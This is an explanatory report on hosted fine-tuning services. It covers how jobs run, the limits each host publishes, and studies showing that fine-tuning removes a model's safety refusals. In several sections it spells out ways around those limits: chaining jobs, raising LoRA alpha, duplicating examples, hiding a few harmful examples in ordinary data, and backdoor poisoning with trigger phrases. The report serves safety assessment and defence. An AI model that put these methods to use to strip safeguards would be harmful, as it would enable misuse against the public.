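# Limits on customer fine-tuning and what model providers should test

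## Hosted fine-tuning and the range of jobs it permits

Fine-tuning is the further training of a working AI model on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer first sets by training the model on an enormous quantity of text. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights again, usually slightly. Customers use it for results that are tedious to get through instructions alone, such as output in a fixed format or support requests sorted the way a particular company sorts them.

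Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it on their own machines. Most developers of the leading commercial models don't release the weights, but some sell fine-tuning as a service. In a hosted fine-tuning service, the customer sends in data and settings, the company trains the model on its own servers, and the customer uses the result over the internet without receiving a copy. The company that developed the model is the provider, and the model that training starts from is the base model. Sometimes a different company, the host, runs the service. For example, Microsoft fine-tunes and serves OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud.

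OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization*, new customers can no longer join, and eligible existing customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027. Microsoft still offers fine-tuning for several of the same models. In *Fine-tune gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini only on Microsoft Foundry*, Microsoft employee davevoutila (2026) reported that hundreds of customers had processed trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) with fine-tuned versions of two of these models.

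### One job, from upload to served model

A job is one fine-tuning run. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* illustrates the process with a toy dataset for a chatbot that is factual but sarcastic. Each line contains a description of the character, a question and the desired answer. One answer correctly names the two explorers who discovered Antarctica, then adds a sarcastic remark about what every school teaches.

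A customer who wants this chatbot writes hundreds of such lines and uploads the file. The service checks the format. The customer then picks a base model, a training method and a few settings, and submits the job, which may wait in a queue. The service screens the data before training. Microsoft, for example, fails a job whose data contains harmful content above a set severity, and tells the customer which categories of harm it found. Training takes minutes to hours. During training, the customer can watch the loss, a number that falls as the model's predictions get closer to the examples. The service also saves checkpoints, which are complete, usable versions of the model, so a customer whose model has begun to memorize the data can go back to an earlier one.

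The finished model then goes through a release check, which is a safety test. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a model can't be deployed on OpenAI's service if it gives too many bad answers in any one of a list of harm categories. If the model passes, the customer deploys it and sends it requests like any other model. The weights stay with the provider. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* says that, for the models it covers, the fine-tuned model "can't be downloaded".

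The customer controls the content of the data, a few settings and, later, the requests sent to the model. The host controls the training code, the defaults, the menu of base models, the checks, and the model itself after training. Microsoft filters the requests and answers of fine-tuned models in real time and looks for patterns of abuse. Human reviewers read samples flagged by the automated system, though customers can apply for an exemption from human review. The host records little about the model itself. From the release check, the service logs only whether the model is deployable.

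A provider sees even less when another company hosts its model. Microsoft does not make customers' training data, requests or answers available to OpenAI. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has a similar restriction on Bedrock, its platform for other companies' models. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that the providers cannot access the accounts where their models run.

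### What the settings do

Training proceeds in small updates. The service takes a batch of examples, works out which direction of change in the weights would reduce the loss on them, and moves the weights a little that way. In symbols, each update in its simplest form is

W ← W − η·g

where W stands for the weights, g for the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and η for the learning rate, which scales the size of the move. The batch size is the number of examples behind each update, and an epoch is one full pass through the dataset. A job with 1,000 examples, a batch size of 10 and 3 epochs therefore makes 1,000 × 3 / 10 = 300 updates. Many services do not let the customer set η itself. They offer a multiplier on a default value that the customer never sees. Price acts as a soft brake on the amount of training, since AWS's *Customize your model to improve its performance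 for your use case* gives the charge as the number of training tokens times the number of epochs.

Hosts often do not train all the weights. They freeze the base model and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the common kind, whose name is short for low-rank adaptation. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. For an n × n matrix W, LoRA leaves W alone and computes with

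W′ = W + BA

where B has n rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the rank, and it sets the adapter's size. With n = 12,288, the width of GPT-3's layers, W holds about 151 million numbers, while B and A at rank 4 hold about 98,000 between them. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. For the whole of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file that each customized version needs from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

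That saving explains much of why hosted fine-tuning exists as a business. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that one server can keep many adapters in memory with a single copy of the base model and answer requests for all of them at once. Rank is therefore at least as much a commercial choice as a safety one. The company's training service uses a default rank of 32, according to its *LoRA Primer*.

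Services offer up to three methods, which differ in what the customer supplies:

- In supervised fine-tuning the customer supplies requests paired with the desired answers, and training makes those answers more likely. The sarcastic chatbot is a job of this type.
- In preference-based fine-tuning the customer supplies two answers to each request, one preferred and one not, and training shifts the model toward the first. On OpenAI's service a further setting, beta, controls how closely the model sticks to its earlier behavior.
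- In reinforcement fine-tuning the customer supplies requests and a grader, a program or another model that scores answers. The service samples several answers to each request, has the grader score them, and makes the high scorers more likely.

Reinforcement fine-tuning can improve an ability only if the base model already has it to some degree, a limit that matters for safety. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a model that never succeeds at a task cannot learn it this way, because there is no successful answer to reward.

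### Jobs, the permitted range and harm

Four things determine a job, and it helps to write them down once:

x = (dataset, method, settings, base model)

This is close to the literal form of a request. The fields of OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* are a model, a training file, and a method with its settings inside it, including the grader if there is one. (Chance also plays a part in training, but services let the customer fix the random seed, which can count as one more setting.)

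The permitted range, P, is the set of all jobs that a service's limits and checks let through. A cap on epochs and data screening both remove jobs from P. The release check does too, because no one can deploy a model that fails it. H(x) is the harm that the model from job x could do as served, with any filters the host applies. Nobody can measure H directly, so evaluators use proxies, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model answers or its score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

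P is larger than a list of limits suggests, because customers can run jobs in sequence. OpenAI and Microsoft both accept an already fine-tuned model as the base model for a new job. A customer who reaches the cap on epochs can submit the resulting model for another job, and unless the host counts epochs across jobs, the cap limits only the epochs in each job, not the total.

With downloadable weights, P has no boundary that anyone can enforce. A person who has the weights can train on any data, with any method, for as long as they can pay for it, and can switch off every filter. When OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it had to decide for itself where to stop testing. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) set the standard as "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in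 *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, made that standard more specific by assuming an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. A developer that releases weights has to guess what attackers could do, whereas the provider of a hosted service can know the limits of P because its own code rejects requests outside them.

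The contrast between closed and open models can be exaggerated. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) argued that selling fine-tuning brings a closed model's risks closer to those of an open one. Its evidence was that researchers had removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The argument seems right for a service with loose limits and weak checks. How well it applies to any other service depends on which jobs that service permits.

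Some arrangements fall in between. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes a service that trains models on the company's machines and then lets the customer download the trained weights. The company's limits apply only until the download, so the service falls outside the definition of a hosted fine-tuning service. Microsoft's service includes some base models whose weights are public, such as gpt-oss-20b. Microsoft can limit fine-tuning jobs on its own servers, but a determined customer can avoid those limits by getting the same base model elsewhere.

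### Three things a job can change

H(x) can rise for different reasons, and they call for different tests.

A fine-tuning job can weaken the model's trained refusals. It can also weaken the external filters if the model learns to get around them. The Stanford researchers needed ten harmful examples and less than $0.20 to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer a wide range of harmful requests, including requests for malware. The examples did not cover those tasks. The researchers concluded that the training had removed a barrier to bad behavior already in the model and had not added any. Training on ordinary, harmless datasets also weakened the barrier, but by less.

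A fine-tuning job can also raise dangerous capabilities, meaning what the model can do once it is willing, but this is much harder than removing refusals. Wallace and colleagues treated the two separately in their work on gpt-oss. To remove refusals, they ran a stage of reinforcement training that rewarded compliance. Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and general ability stayed intact. To raise capability in biology, they collected specialist datasets, trained the model to use a web browser, and built a set of laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. On one test of long written answers, the fine-tuned model scored above the human expert baseline. The released model had scored zero because it refused to answer, so the improvement is weak evidence of new knowledge. Refusal had never been the main obstacle to finding errors in protocols, and on that task the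 model still fell short of the experts after training on that skill.

The risk is roughly the product of how far fine-tuning removes a model's refusals and how capable the base model is. Using ten examples to remove the refusals of a model with little dangerous knowledge does limited harm, but the same examples could do a great deal of harm with a much more capable base model.

The last kind of change is to the model's general behavior, such as its tone, its honesty and how readily it flatters, on requests unrelated to weapons or malware. The sarcastic chatbot is a deliberate and harmless example. The customer trains it on a few trivia questions and wants it to answer every question sarcastically. Fine-tuning could spread an unwanted trait in the same way, and a test that counts refusals would miss it.

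### The maximum or the average

To assess whether a service is safe, a provider could try to estimate the maximum of H(x) over all x in P, which is the harm from the worst permitted job, or the average of H(x) over the jobs that customers actually run, which describes the typical job. The average cannot exceed the maximum, so a low maximum guarantees a low average, but the maximum can be high even when the average is low.

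A hypothetical service shows how far apart they can be. It has one base model, one method and two settings: the number of epochs (1 or 5) and the learning rate (low or high). H is the percentage of a fixed list of dangerous requests that the resulting model answers. For simplicity, H is assumed to depend only on the two settings.

| Epochs | Learning rate | Share of customers' jobs | H |
|---|---|---|---|
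| 1 | low | 90% | 2 |
| 5 | low | 6% | 5 |
| 1 | high | 3.9% | 10 |
| 5 | high | 0.1% | 80 |

The maximum is 80. The average is 0.90 × 2 + 0.06 × 5 + 0.039 × 10 + 0.001 × 80, or about 2.6. A host trying to lower the maximum would make different changes from one trying to lower the average. If the host forbids combining 5 epochs with a high learning rate, the maximum drops from 80 to 10, but the average only falls to about 2.5, assuming those few customers leave. If the host improves its default recipe so that the most common job scores 1 instead of 2, the average falls by about a third, to 1.7, and the maximum stays at 80.

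In a real service, x also includes the dataset, and there are too many possible datasets to list, so a provider can't compute the maximum or the average from a table. It has to search for the maximum and estimate the average from a sample. The search requires only the limits, access to the checks and some computing power. The sample requires records of the jobs customers run, which a provider may not have if its models are hosted on another company's servers.

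## The limits that services publish

The settings are the easiest to limit of the four things that determine a job, and most hosts publish at least some of their limits, which vary a lot. On Bedrock, customers can train Amazon's own Nova models for at most 5 epochs, according to AWS's *Custom model hyperparameters* (a hyperparameter is a training setting). OpenAI, which is closing its service, accepts 50. Google Cloud caps the dataset in both its guide to supervised tuning and *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, but its instructions for starting a job, *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning*, give no range for epochs or the learning rate. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* lists the settings without numeric ranges.

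Two services that let customers download the trained weights, Together AI and Tinker, are also useful for comparison. Together AI trains and serves open-weight models, and its *Fine-tuning* documents the settings. Thinking Machines' *ServiceClient* covers Tinker's main functions.

In the table, ranges run from the minimum to the maximum, with the default in brackets. A dash means the host's documentation of these settings gives no value, but the host may still enforce a limit.

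| Service and models | As of | Dataset cap | Epochs | Learning rate | Batch size | Adapter size | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud: Gemini | Dec 2025 to Aug 2026 | 1 GB; 10 million text examples | no range (depends on dataset size) | multiplier, no range (1) | — | 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16; some models stop at 8 | supervised, preference |
| AWS Bedrock: Nova | July 2026 | — | 1–5 (2) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ (10⁻⁵) | — | — | — |
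| AWS Bedrock: Claude 3 | July 2026 | — | 1–10 (2) | multiplier, 0.1–2 (1) | 4–256 (32) | — | — |
| AWS Bedrock: Llama 3.1 | July 2026 | — | 1–10 (5), adjustable | 5×10⁻⁶ to 0.1 (10⁻⁴) | always 1 | — | — |
| AWS Bedrock: Cohere Command | July 2026 | — | 1–100 (1), adjustable | 5×10⁻⁶ to 0.1 (10⁻⁵) | always 8 | — | — |
| OpenAI | Nov 2026 | — | 1–50 (auto) | multiplier, above 0, no maximum (auto) | 1–256 (auto) | — | supervised, preference, reinforcement |
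| Microsoft Foundry: OpenAI models | June 2026; dataset July 2025 | 8 GB upload | no range (auto) | multiplier, no range (auto) | no range (auto) | — | supervised, preference, reinforcement |
| Together AI | May 2026 | 25 GB | 1–20 (1) | 10⁻⁸ to 0.01 (10⁻⁵) | varies by model (maximum) | rank 1–64 (8), or no adapter | supervised, preference |
| Thinking Machines: Tinker | Nov 2026 | — | no such setting | no range | the customer's program decides | rank, no range (32) | supervised, reinforcement, the customer's own |

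Some dataset caps limit the upload more than the training. Microsoft accepts files of up to 512 MB when uploaded in one piece and up to 8 GB when uploaded in parts. Google's cap drops to 300,000 examples when they include images, sound or video. Bedrock's limits differ by base model, so no single AWS figure can be compared with OpenAI's.

### The forms a limit takes

A hard bound is a value beyond which the service refuses the job. How much it restricts customers depends on how far it is from the values they would want. The highest learning rate allowed is 10 times the default for Nova, 1,000 times for Llama 3.1, and 10,000 times for Cohere's Command. For two older Amazon models, Titan Text Lite and Express, AWS lets customers enter any rate from 0 to 1, and 1 is 100,000 times the default. AWS warns that raising the rate can make training unstable. A rate of 1 would almost certainly ruin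 a language model, so that bound doesn't restrict customers in practice.

Other bounds allow only one value. The batch size for Llama 3.1 on Bedrock has a minimum and maximum of 1. In July 2025, Together AI's *Fine-tuning Models* listed 8 as both the minimum and maximum batch size for training an adapter on Llama 3.3 70B.

The bounds also combine. With N examples, E epochs and a batch size of B, the number of updates times the learning rate η gives a crude measure of how hard a job can push the weights:

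push = η × N × E / B

On the same dataset, Nova allows up to 2.5 times the default number of epochs and 10 times the default learning rate, for a maximum push of 25 times the default. Claude 3 lets the customer raise the epochs from 2 to 10, cut the batch size from 32 to 4 and double the learning rate, so its maximum is 5 × 8 × 2 = 80 times the default. For Llama 3.1, the maximum is 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 times. The measure is rough, since successive updates partly cancel out and training breaks down at extreme learning rates. Still, comparing only the learning-rate column would wrongly suggest that Claude 3 has stricter limits than Nova.

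Some limits are adjustable quotas, which the host can raise for a particular customer. AWS lists the epoch limits for Llama 3.1 and Cohere's models as adjustable, but does not say how far it will raise them or on what grounds. The permitted range therefore differs between customers, and a provider that tests jobs of up to 10 epochs has covered only the accounts with the standard quota. Google's quota limits how many jobs a project can run at once. The default is at least one, and customers can ask for more. This quota slows a customer down but does not restrict which jobs they can run.

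A limit stated as a multiplier does not reveal the actual learning rate unless the default is also published. For Claude 3, AWS lets customers set the learning rate to between 0.1 and 2 times a default that it does not publish. Outsiders therefore know that the highest allowed rate is 20 times the lowest, but not what either rate is. AWS can also change the default without changing its published limits. Google Cloud and OpenAI also use multipliers, and neither gives a maximum. OpenAI states only that the multiplier must be above zero.

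OpenAI's epochs, batch size and learning rate multiplier all default to "auto", which means OpenAI picks the values. Google chooses the default number of epochs from the size of the dataset, using its own benchmark results, and recommends that customers keep the default settings for their first job. AWS gives similar advice. Many customers probably follow it, so the defaults strongly influence the typical job, but they don't limit the worst permitted job as long as customers can override them.

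An automatic setting is a limit only if the host accepts no other value. Microsoft's reference lists only "auto" for all three settings, but Microsoft probably accepts other values, because it also suggests a smaller learning rate to avoid overfitting (memorizing the examples at the expense of new cases). That suggestion would be useless to customers who could not set the rate. Microsoft does say that the service it runs on its own computing capacity has fewer options than the one it calls managed compute.

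Finally, a host can disclose its limits only to customers who request them. In May 2026, Together AI published one set of ranges for all its models. By November, it was using its list of models to direct customers to a command that reports the limits for one model at a time. Together AI's *Get model limits* describes the reply, which includes the maximum epochs, the lowest and highest learning rates, the batch sizes, the highest adapter rank and whether the customer can train all the weights. Getting the numbers requires an account key. For an assessor who has a key, the reply is better than a general table because it applies to the exact model in question. It gives only the current limits, so anyone who wants to know later what they were has to save the replies. The Together AI row in the table may no longer be correct for every model.

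### What the limits are for

In this documentation, none of the six hosts justifies a numeric limit as a safety measure. Their reasons concern money, memory and the quality of the result. AWS notes that every extra epoch adds to the cost. Together AI's *Create job* warns that more epochs raise the cost and the risk of overfitting, that larger batches use more memory, and that too high a learning rate may cause instability. Together AI also generally sets a lower maximum batch size when customers train all the weights, again because of memory. Google cautions that larger adapters need more data and longer training.

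Safety could still have played a part. A host might not say so, because explaining which setting is dangerous would help the people it wants to stop. But the numbers fit an engineering explanation better. In December 2025, Google Cloud allowed adapter sizes up to 16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only up to 8 for the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. The cap was also 8 for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, an older and lighter model, so the lower cap doesn't seem to reflect caution about more capable models. Amazon's limits vary in a similar way. AWS permits up to 100 epochs for training all of a model's weights outside Bedrock, though the models there may not be the same as those on Bedrock.

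OpenAI's limit on beta is the clearest case of a published limit that isn't designed to protect trained refusals. In preference-based fine-tuning, a higher beta keeps the model closer to its earlier behavior. OpenAI accepts any beta above zero, up to a maximum of 2. A host that wanted to use beta to protect refusals would instead set a meaningful minimum.

Limits set for commercial or technical reasons can still make a service safer, and later sections discuss how much each one helps. Their purpose matters because a host that set a cap to save memory may raise it when memory gets cheaper, without asking anyone whether the change is safe. If a provider's safety case depends on a cap that another company controls, the provider needs notice before the cap changes.

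### What an outside assessor cannot reconstruct

An assessor could try to imitate a service's permitted range by running equivalent jobs on an open-weight model. Nova is one of the better cases for this because AWS publishes actual learning rates, but its list of Nova settings does not specify whether Bedrock trains an adapter or all the weights. Thinking Machines reports that training an adapter takes a learning rate about 10 times as high as training all the weights. Nova's maximum rate is also 10 times its default, so the assessor can't tell whether the maximum is aggressive or ordinary.

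OpenAI's documentation has larger gaps. Its job reference gives no actual learning rate, no rule for what "auto" chooses and no adapter size. The limits OpenAI publishes also differ between documents. The November 2026 reference has the ranges in the table, while OpenAI's *Methods*, as of April 2026, listed the same preference-training settings without ranges. Google publishes its adapter sizes but does not define the unit. The sizes are probably LoRA ranks, in which case Google's largest adapter has a quarter of the rank of Together AI's largest.

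A published bound can also mean less than it appears to, because a customer can get around it with a setting that has no bound. Many LoRA services include a scaling factor, alpha, which changes the formula for the adapted weights to

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where r is the rank. In its documentation for training outside Bedrock, AWS notes that the effective learning rate scales with α/r. Together AI caps the learning rate at 0.01 but gives only a minimum for alpha. At rank 8, a customer who raises alpha from 8 to 800 makes the effective rate 100 times as high and leaves the learning rate itself untouched. Together AI may enforce a maximum that it doesn't publish, but an outsider who relied on the published range would miss this.

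Running jobs in sequence gets around a cap on rank much as it does a cap on epochs. If a follow-up job on Together AI has different adapter settings from the first, the service normally merges the old adapter into the base weights and trains a fresh one. After two such jobs the model computes with

W″ = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

Each job's adapter update has a rank of at most r, but when the service merges two updates into the model, their sum can have a rank of up to 2r. The cap of 64 therefore applies to each job, not to the finished model. However, some of Together AI's base models support only adapters, which the service cannot merge into them. For these models, it rejects a follow-up job unless the adapter settings match exactly, so the cap holds however many jobs the customer runs.

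Sequences like this are normal practice. Google Cloud recommends that customers run supervised fine-tuning first, typically for one or two epochs, and then apply preference tuning to the resulting model. An assessor who considers one job at a time would miss this procedure.

An assessor with an account can avoid some of this guesswork by submitting jobs and testing the resulting models. Hidden defaults matter less because the service applies them to each job. But the assessor must pay for every job, get each dataset past the host's screening, and learns about the service only as it was configured at the time. If a later test gives a different result, the assessor has no direct way to tell whether the host changed a default. Thinking Machines' reference for Tinker at least includes a software version number, so readers can tell which release it describes.

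### A short menu or the whole training loop

Tinker has few of these hidden defaults because the customer chooses most of the settings. Instead of filling in a form and leaving the host to run the training, as on the other services, the customer writes a short program that directs the training step by step, and the company's machines do the heavy computation. One command computes the gradient on a batch of examples. Another updates the weights, using a learning rate the customer supplies (Thinking Machines uses 10⁻⁴ in its example). Other commands generate answers from the partly trained model and save its state.

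The service has no setting for epochs, so it does not cap them. The customer's program controls which examples go into each batch, how often examples are repeated and when training stops. It can change the learning rate at every update. The customer also chooses which groups of layers get an adapter.

A service with a menu fixes the form of the loss for each method, but Tinker lets customers write their own loss function, within technical restrictions. Thinking Machines requires, for example, that the function use only standard mathematical operations and contain no branches that depend on the values it receives. These rules let the company run the function on its own servers, and they don't restrict what the customer trains the model to do.

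Thinking Machines tends to give advice where other hosts set a maximum. Its *API Reference* lists the learning rate and the adapter rank without ranges. Its rule of thumb for supervised training is that the adapter should have at least as many weights as there are tokens in the dataset's answers, so 10,000 answers of 300 tokens each would call for at least 3 million weights. The fixed limits are that customers can train only adapters, only for the listed models, and only on texts up to a maximum length.

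Price is the other constraint. A job that makes 5 passes over 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each processes 25 million tokens. At the rates in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, as of November 2026, that costs about $10 on OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b and $800 on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights. The well-funded attacker in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss could easily afford either.

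An assessor testing Nova can combine the 5 possible numbers of epochs with, say, 5 learning rates spread across the range, which gives 25 combinations to try on each dataset. Tinker customers can change the data, the learning rate and the loss from one update to the next, so an assessor can't list the combinations in the same way. The assessor has to decide what a skilled attacker would plausibly do, as with downloadable weights.

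## Dataset size and number of training passes

A cap on the dataset limits how much different material a model can learn from, and a cap on epochs limits how often training goes over it. Together with the batch size, they set the number of updates:

updates = examples × epochs ÷ batch size

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small open-weight models on 14,624 ordinary instructions and answers, with a batch size of 64. One pass took about 229 updates (14,624 ÷ 64), and five passes took about 1,140. A customer with only 1,000 examples would need 73 passes to reach 1,140 updates at the same batch size. OpenAI's cap of 50 passes rules that out, but halving the batch size to 32 lowers the number needed to 37.

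### Which cap binds

Google Cloud limits a Gemini dataset file to 1 GB and 10 million text examples. A file at both limits would average 100 bytes per example. English text takes roughly 4 bytes per token, so that is about 25 tokens for the question, the answer and the labels that mark which is which. Few real datasets have examples that short, so a file will usually reach the size limit first. At 500 tokens per example, it is full after 500,000 examples, a twentieth of the number allowed. At Google's maximum of 131,072 tokens per example, it is full after about 1,900.

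In practice, then, the file size cap limits how much data a customer can use. It allows about 250 million tokens, or the text of about 2,000 books, however the customer divides them up.

The total amount of training also depends on the number of epochs, and few hosts publish caps on both dataset size and epochs. Google caps datasets at 250 million tokens but publishes no epoch cap, so the total has no published limit. Together AI's caps of 25 GB and 20 epochs allow about 125 billion training tokens, a total that hardly any customer would approach.

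### Ten harmful examples in 2023

Removing a model's refusals can take far less data than any of these caps allow. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, the study behind the Stanford HAI policy brief. They paired 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests from an existing collection with harmful answers, then trained two models on the pairs for 5 epochs. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They then gave each model 330 different harmful requests, spread evenly over 11 categories of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The percentages below are the share of answers with the worst grade.

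| Harmful examples | Updates (Llama) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 5 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 25 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 50 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

The smallest Llama job trained on 10 examples for 5 passes with a batch size of 10, so it made 5 updates. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10 examples did almost as much damage as 100. To prevent this, a provider would have to cap datasets at fewer than 10 examples, which is too few for a useful fine-tuning service.

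Both models are long out of date, and these results don't show how many examples a current hosted model would need. The weakness has persisted, at least in open-weight models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of attack on 21 such models, five of which had special defenses against harmful use or tampering. They tested 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. For every model, at least one attack made it widely compliant with harmful requests while lowering its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth.

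Hossain and colleagues also point out that developers of such defenses often report that they survive thousands or tens of thousands of updates, but when other researchers attack them, the best survive several hundred. With a batch size of 8 and 5 epochs, 500 updates take only 800 examples, so even a defense that survived that many would not make a typical dataset cap useful.

### The number of harmful examples and their share

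Qi and colleagues trained on nothing but harmful examples. A customer who wants to avoid notice would more likely hide a few of them in an ordinary dataset, and there the size of the dataset matters more. Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, first trained Llama3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using 10,000 examples of good behavior. They then fine-tuned it on grade-school math problems with some harmful examples mixed in, and counted how many of 1,000 answers to harmful test requests were harmful. They varied the harmful share and the size of the dataset separately. Here the results are in order of the number of harmful examples:

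| Harmful examples | Size of dataset | Harmful share | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 16.2% |
| 150 | 1,500 | 10% | 38.7% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 10% | 55.7% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 10% | 63.2% |
| 300 | 1,000 | 30% | 57.3% |
| 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 71.3% |

The number of harmful examples predicts the damage better than their share of the dataset does. With the share held at 10%, harmful answers nearly quadrupled as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 2,500 examples. The 250 harmful examples in the largest dataset did slightly more damage than 300 in a dataset of 1,000, perhaps because a larger dataset also means more training updates.

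A cap of 1,000 examples would have held back a customer who kept the share at 10%, but that customer could have stayed under the cap and raised the share to 50%. The cap helps here only if something else, such as data screening, keeps the share low.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern for harmful behavior that appears only when a request contains a trigger phrase. The number of bad examples largely determined the attack's success, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

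Unlike neutral filler, examples of refusals train the model against giving harmful answers. When Qi and colleagues added 100 refusals to their 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding ten refusals lowered it only to 72.1%. A host could add refusals to every customer's dataset, though in these tests the models never became as safe as they had been before fine-tuning.

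None of these counts works as a general threshold. A hundred harmful examples did much less damage in Ham and colleagues' experiment than ten did in Qi and colleagues'. The two experiments used different base models and different tests, and only Ham and colleagues used math problems. Qi and colleagues also trained and tested their models with a standing instruction to carry out whatever the user asks.

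The base model's earlier safety training also matters. When Ham and colleagues first trained the model on 10,000 examples of good behavior, fine-tuning it on 100 harmful examples led to 16.2% harmful answers. With only 1,000 examples of good behavior, the rate was 48.1%. With 500 harmful examples, the two rates were closer, at 71.3% and 79.8%. More safety training raised the number of harmful examples needed to undo it, but a determined customer could supply them.

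Which examples are used can also matter more than how many. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, selected for how they would change the model's weights, made attacks succeed over 70% of the time, compared with 13% for 100 harmless examples picked at random.

### More passes over the same data

Studies disagree about whether extra epochs make a model less safe. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the number of epochs made little difference when the dataset had 100 harmful examples, but a large difference when it had ten examples that were designed to make the model obedient and were not openly harmful. With the ten-example dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to 7.3% of the test requests after 3 epochs, 49.1% after 5 and 87.3% after 10. The corresponding rates for Llama-2-7b-Chat were 54.2%, 72.1% and 68.2%.

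Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data for up to 5 epochs. Harmfulness rose in the first epoch, then either kept rising or stayed level, depending on the model and dataset. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) reports that safety declined steadily with each epoch when Qwen2.5-7B was trained on math problems mixed with harmful examples.

Some of the disagreement could be noise. Fraser and colleagues ran each job five times, changing only the random seed. The largest gap came after 4 epochs, when one copy of the model complied with 73% of harmful requests and another with 82%. Researchers who train only one model per setting can easily mistake a difference of that size for an effect of the number of epochs.

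The effect of extra passes may depend on how much the model still has to learn from the data. A job with ten examples makes few updates per pass, so extra passes can matter a lot. Once the model has learned its examples, further passes add little, and Qi and colleagues suggest that overfitting may even make it worse at giving harmful answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers some evidence that the amount learned matters. In most of its experiments, bad behavior outside the subject of the training data increased as the training loss fell, and changing the learning schedule made little difference. If that holds generally, an assessor who compares jobs should match them by training loss as well as by number of passes.

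Extra passes can also replace extra examples when the aim is to improve a skill. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on worked solutions with long chains of reasoning. They compared one pass over 51,200 examples with 128 passes over 400 examples, both of which take 51,200 updates at a batch size of 1. On difficult math and science questions, the Olmo3-7B model scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher with the 400 repeated examples. The repetition caused no more forgetting of other abilities than the single pass did.

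Gains from repetition faded at around 32 to 64 epochs, once the model had memorized the training data. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, did best at 8 epochs and had lost more than half of that score by 128. Much of the improvement came from learning to finish reasoning. After a single pass over the large dataset, Olmo3-7B reached the end of its reasoning in only 24% of its answers, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs on a smaller dataset. The model seems to have learned through repetition how to use abilities it mostly had already, but it can't learn facts this way if they are missing from the examples.

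A dataset cap without an epoch cap does little to limit repeated training on the same examples. An epoch cap alone is no better, because a customer can duplicate examples in the file. With 25 copies of each of 400 examples, the file has 10,000 lines, and 5 epochs amount to 125 passes over each example. To limit repetition, the host has to remove duplicates or cap total training tokens across successive jobs.

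Copying also gets around a minimum dataset size, which a host might set to rule out jobs with ten examples. A customer can reach the minimum by adding harmless filler or by copying the harmful examples. Filler may weaken the effect, as it probably did for Ham and colleagues, but copies don't dilute the harmful examples. Qi and colleagues paid less than $0.20 for their ten-example job, so even a file 100 times as large would have cost them less than $20.

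### Teaching a model something new

The case for a dataset cap is stronger when the customer wants to add dangerous knowledge that the base model lacks. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides the strongest evidence. It removed text related to biological weapons from the data before training its models, then tried to teach them that knowledge by fine-tuning on biology papers. The filtered models resisted this attack even after two passes totaling 305 million tokens. With 16 texts of up to 2,048 tokens in each batch, that comes to over 9,000 updates.

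At 4 bytes per token, the roughly 150 million different tokens in that attack take up about 0.6 GB, which is within Google's 1 GB limit. The attack fell short because the model lacked the relevant knowledge. A cap of, say, 10 MB would be far below an amount of data that had already proved insufficient.

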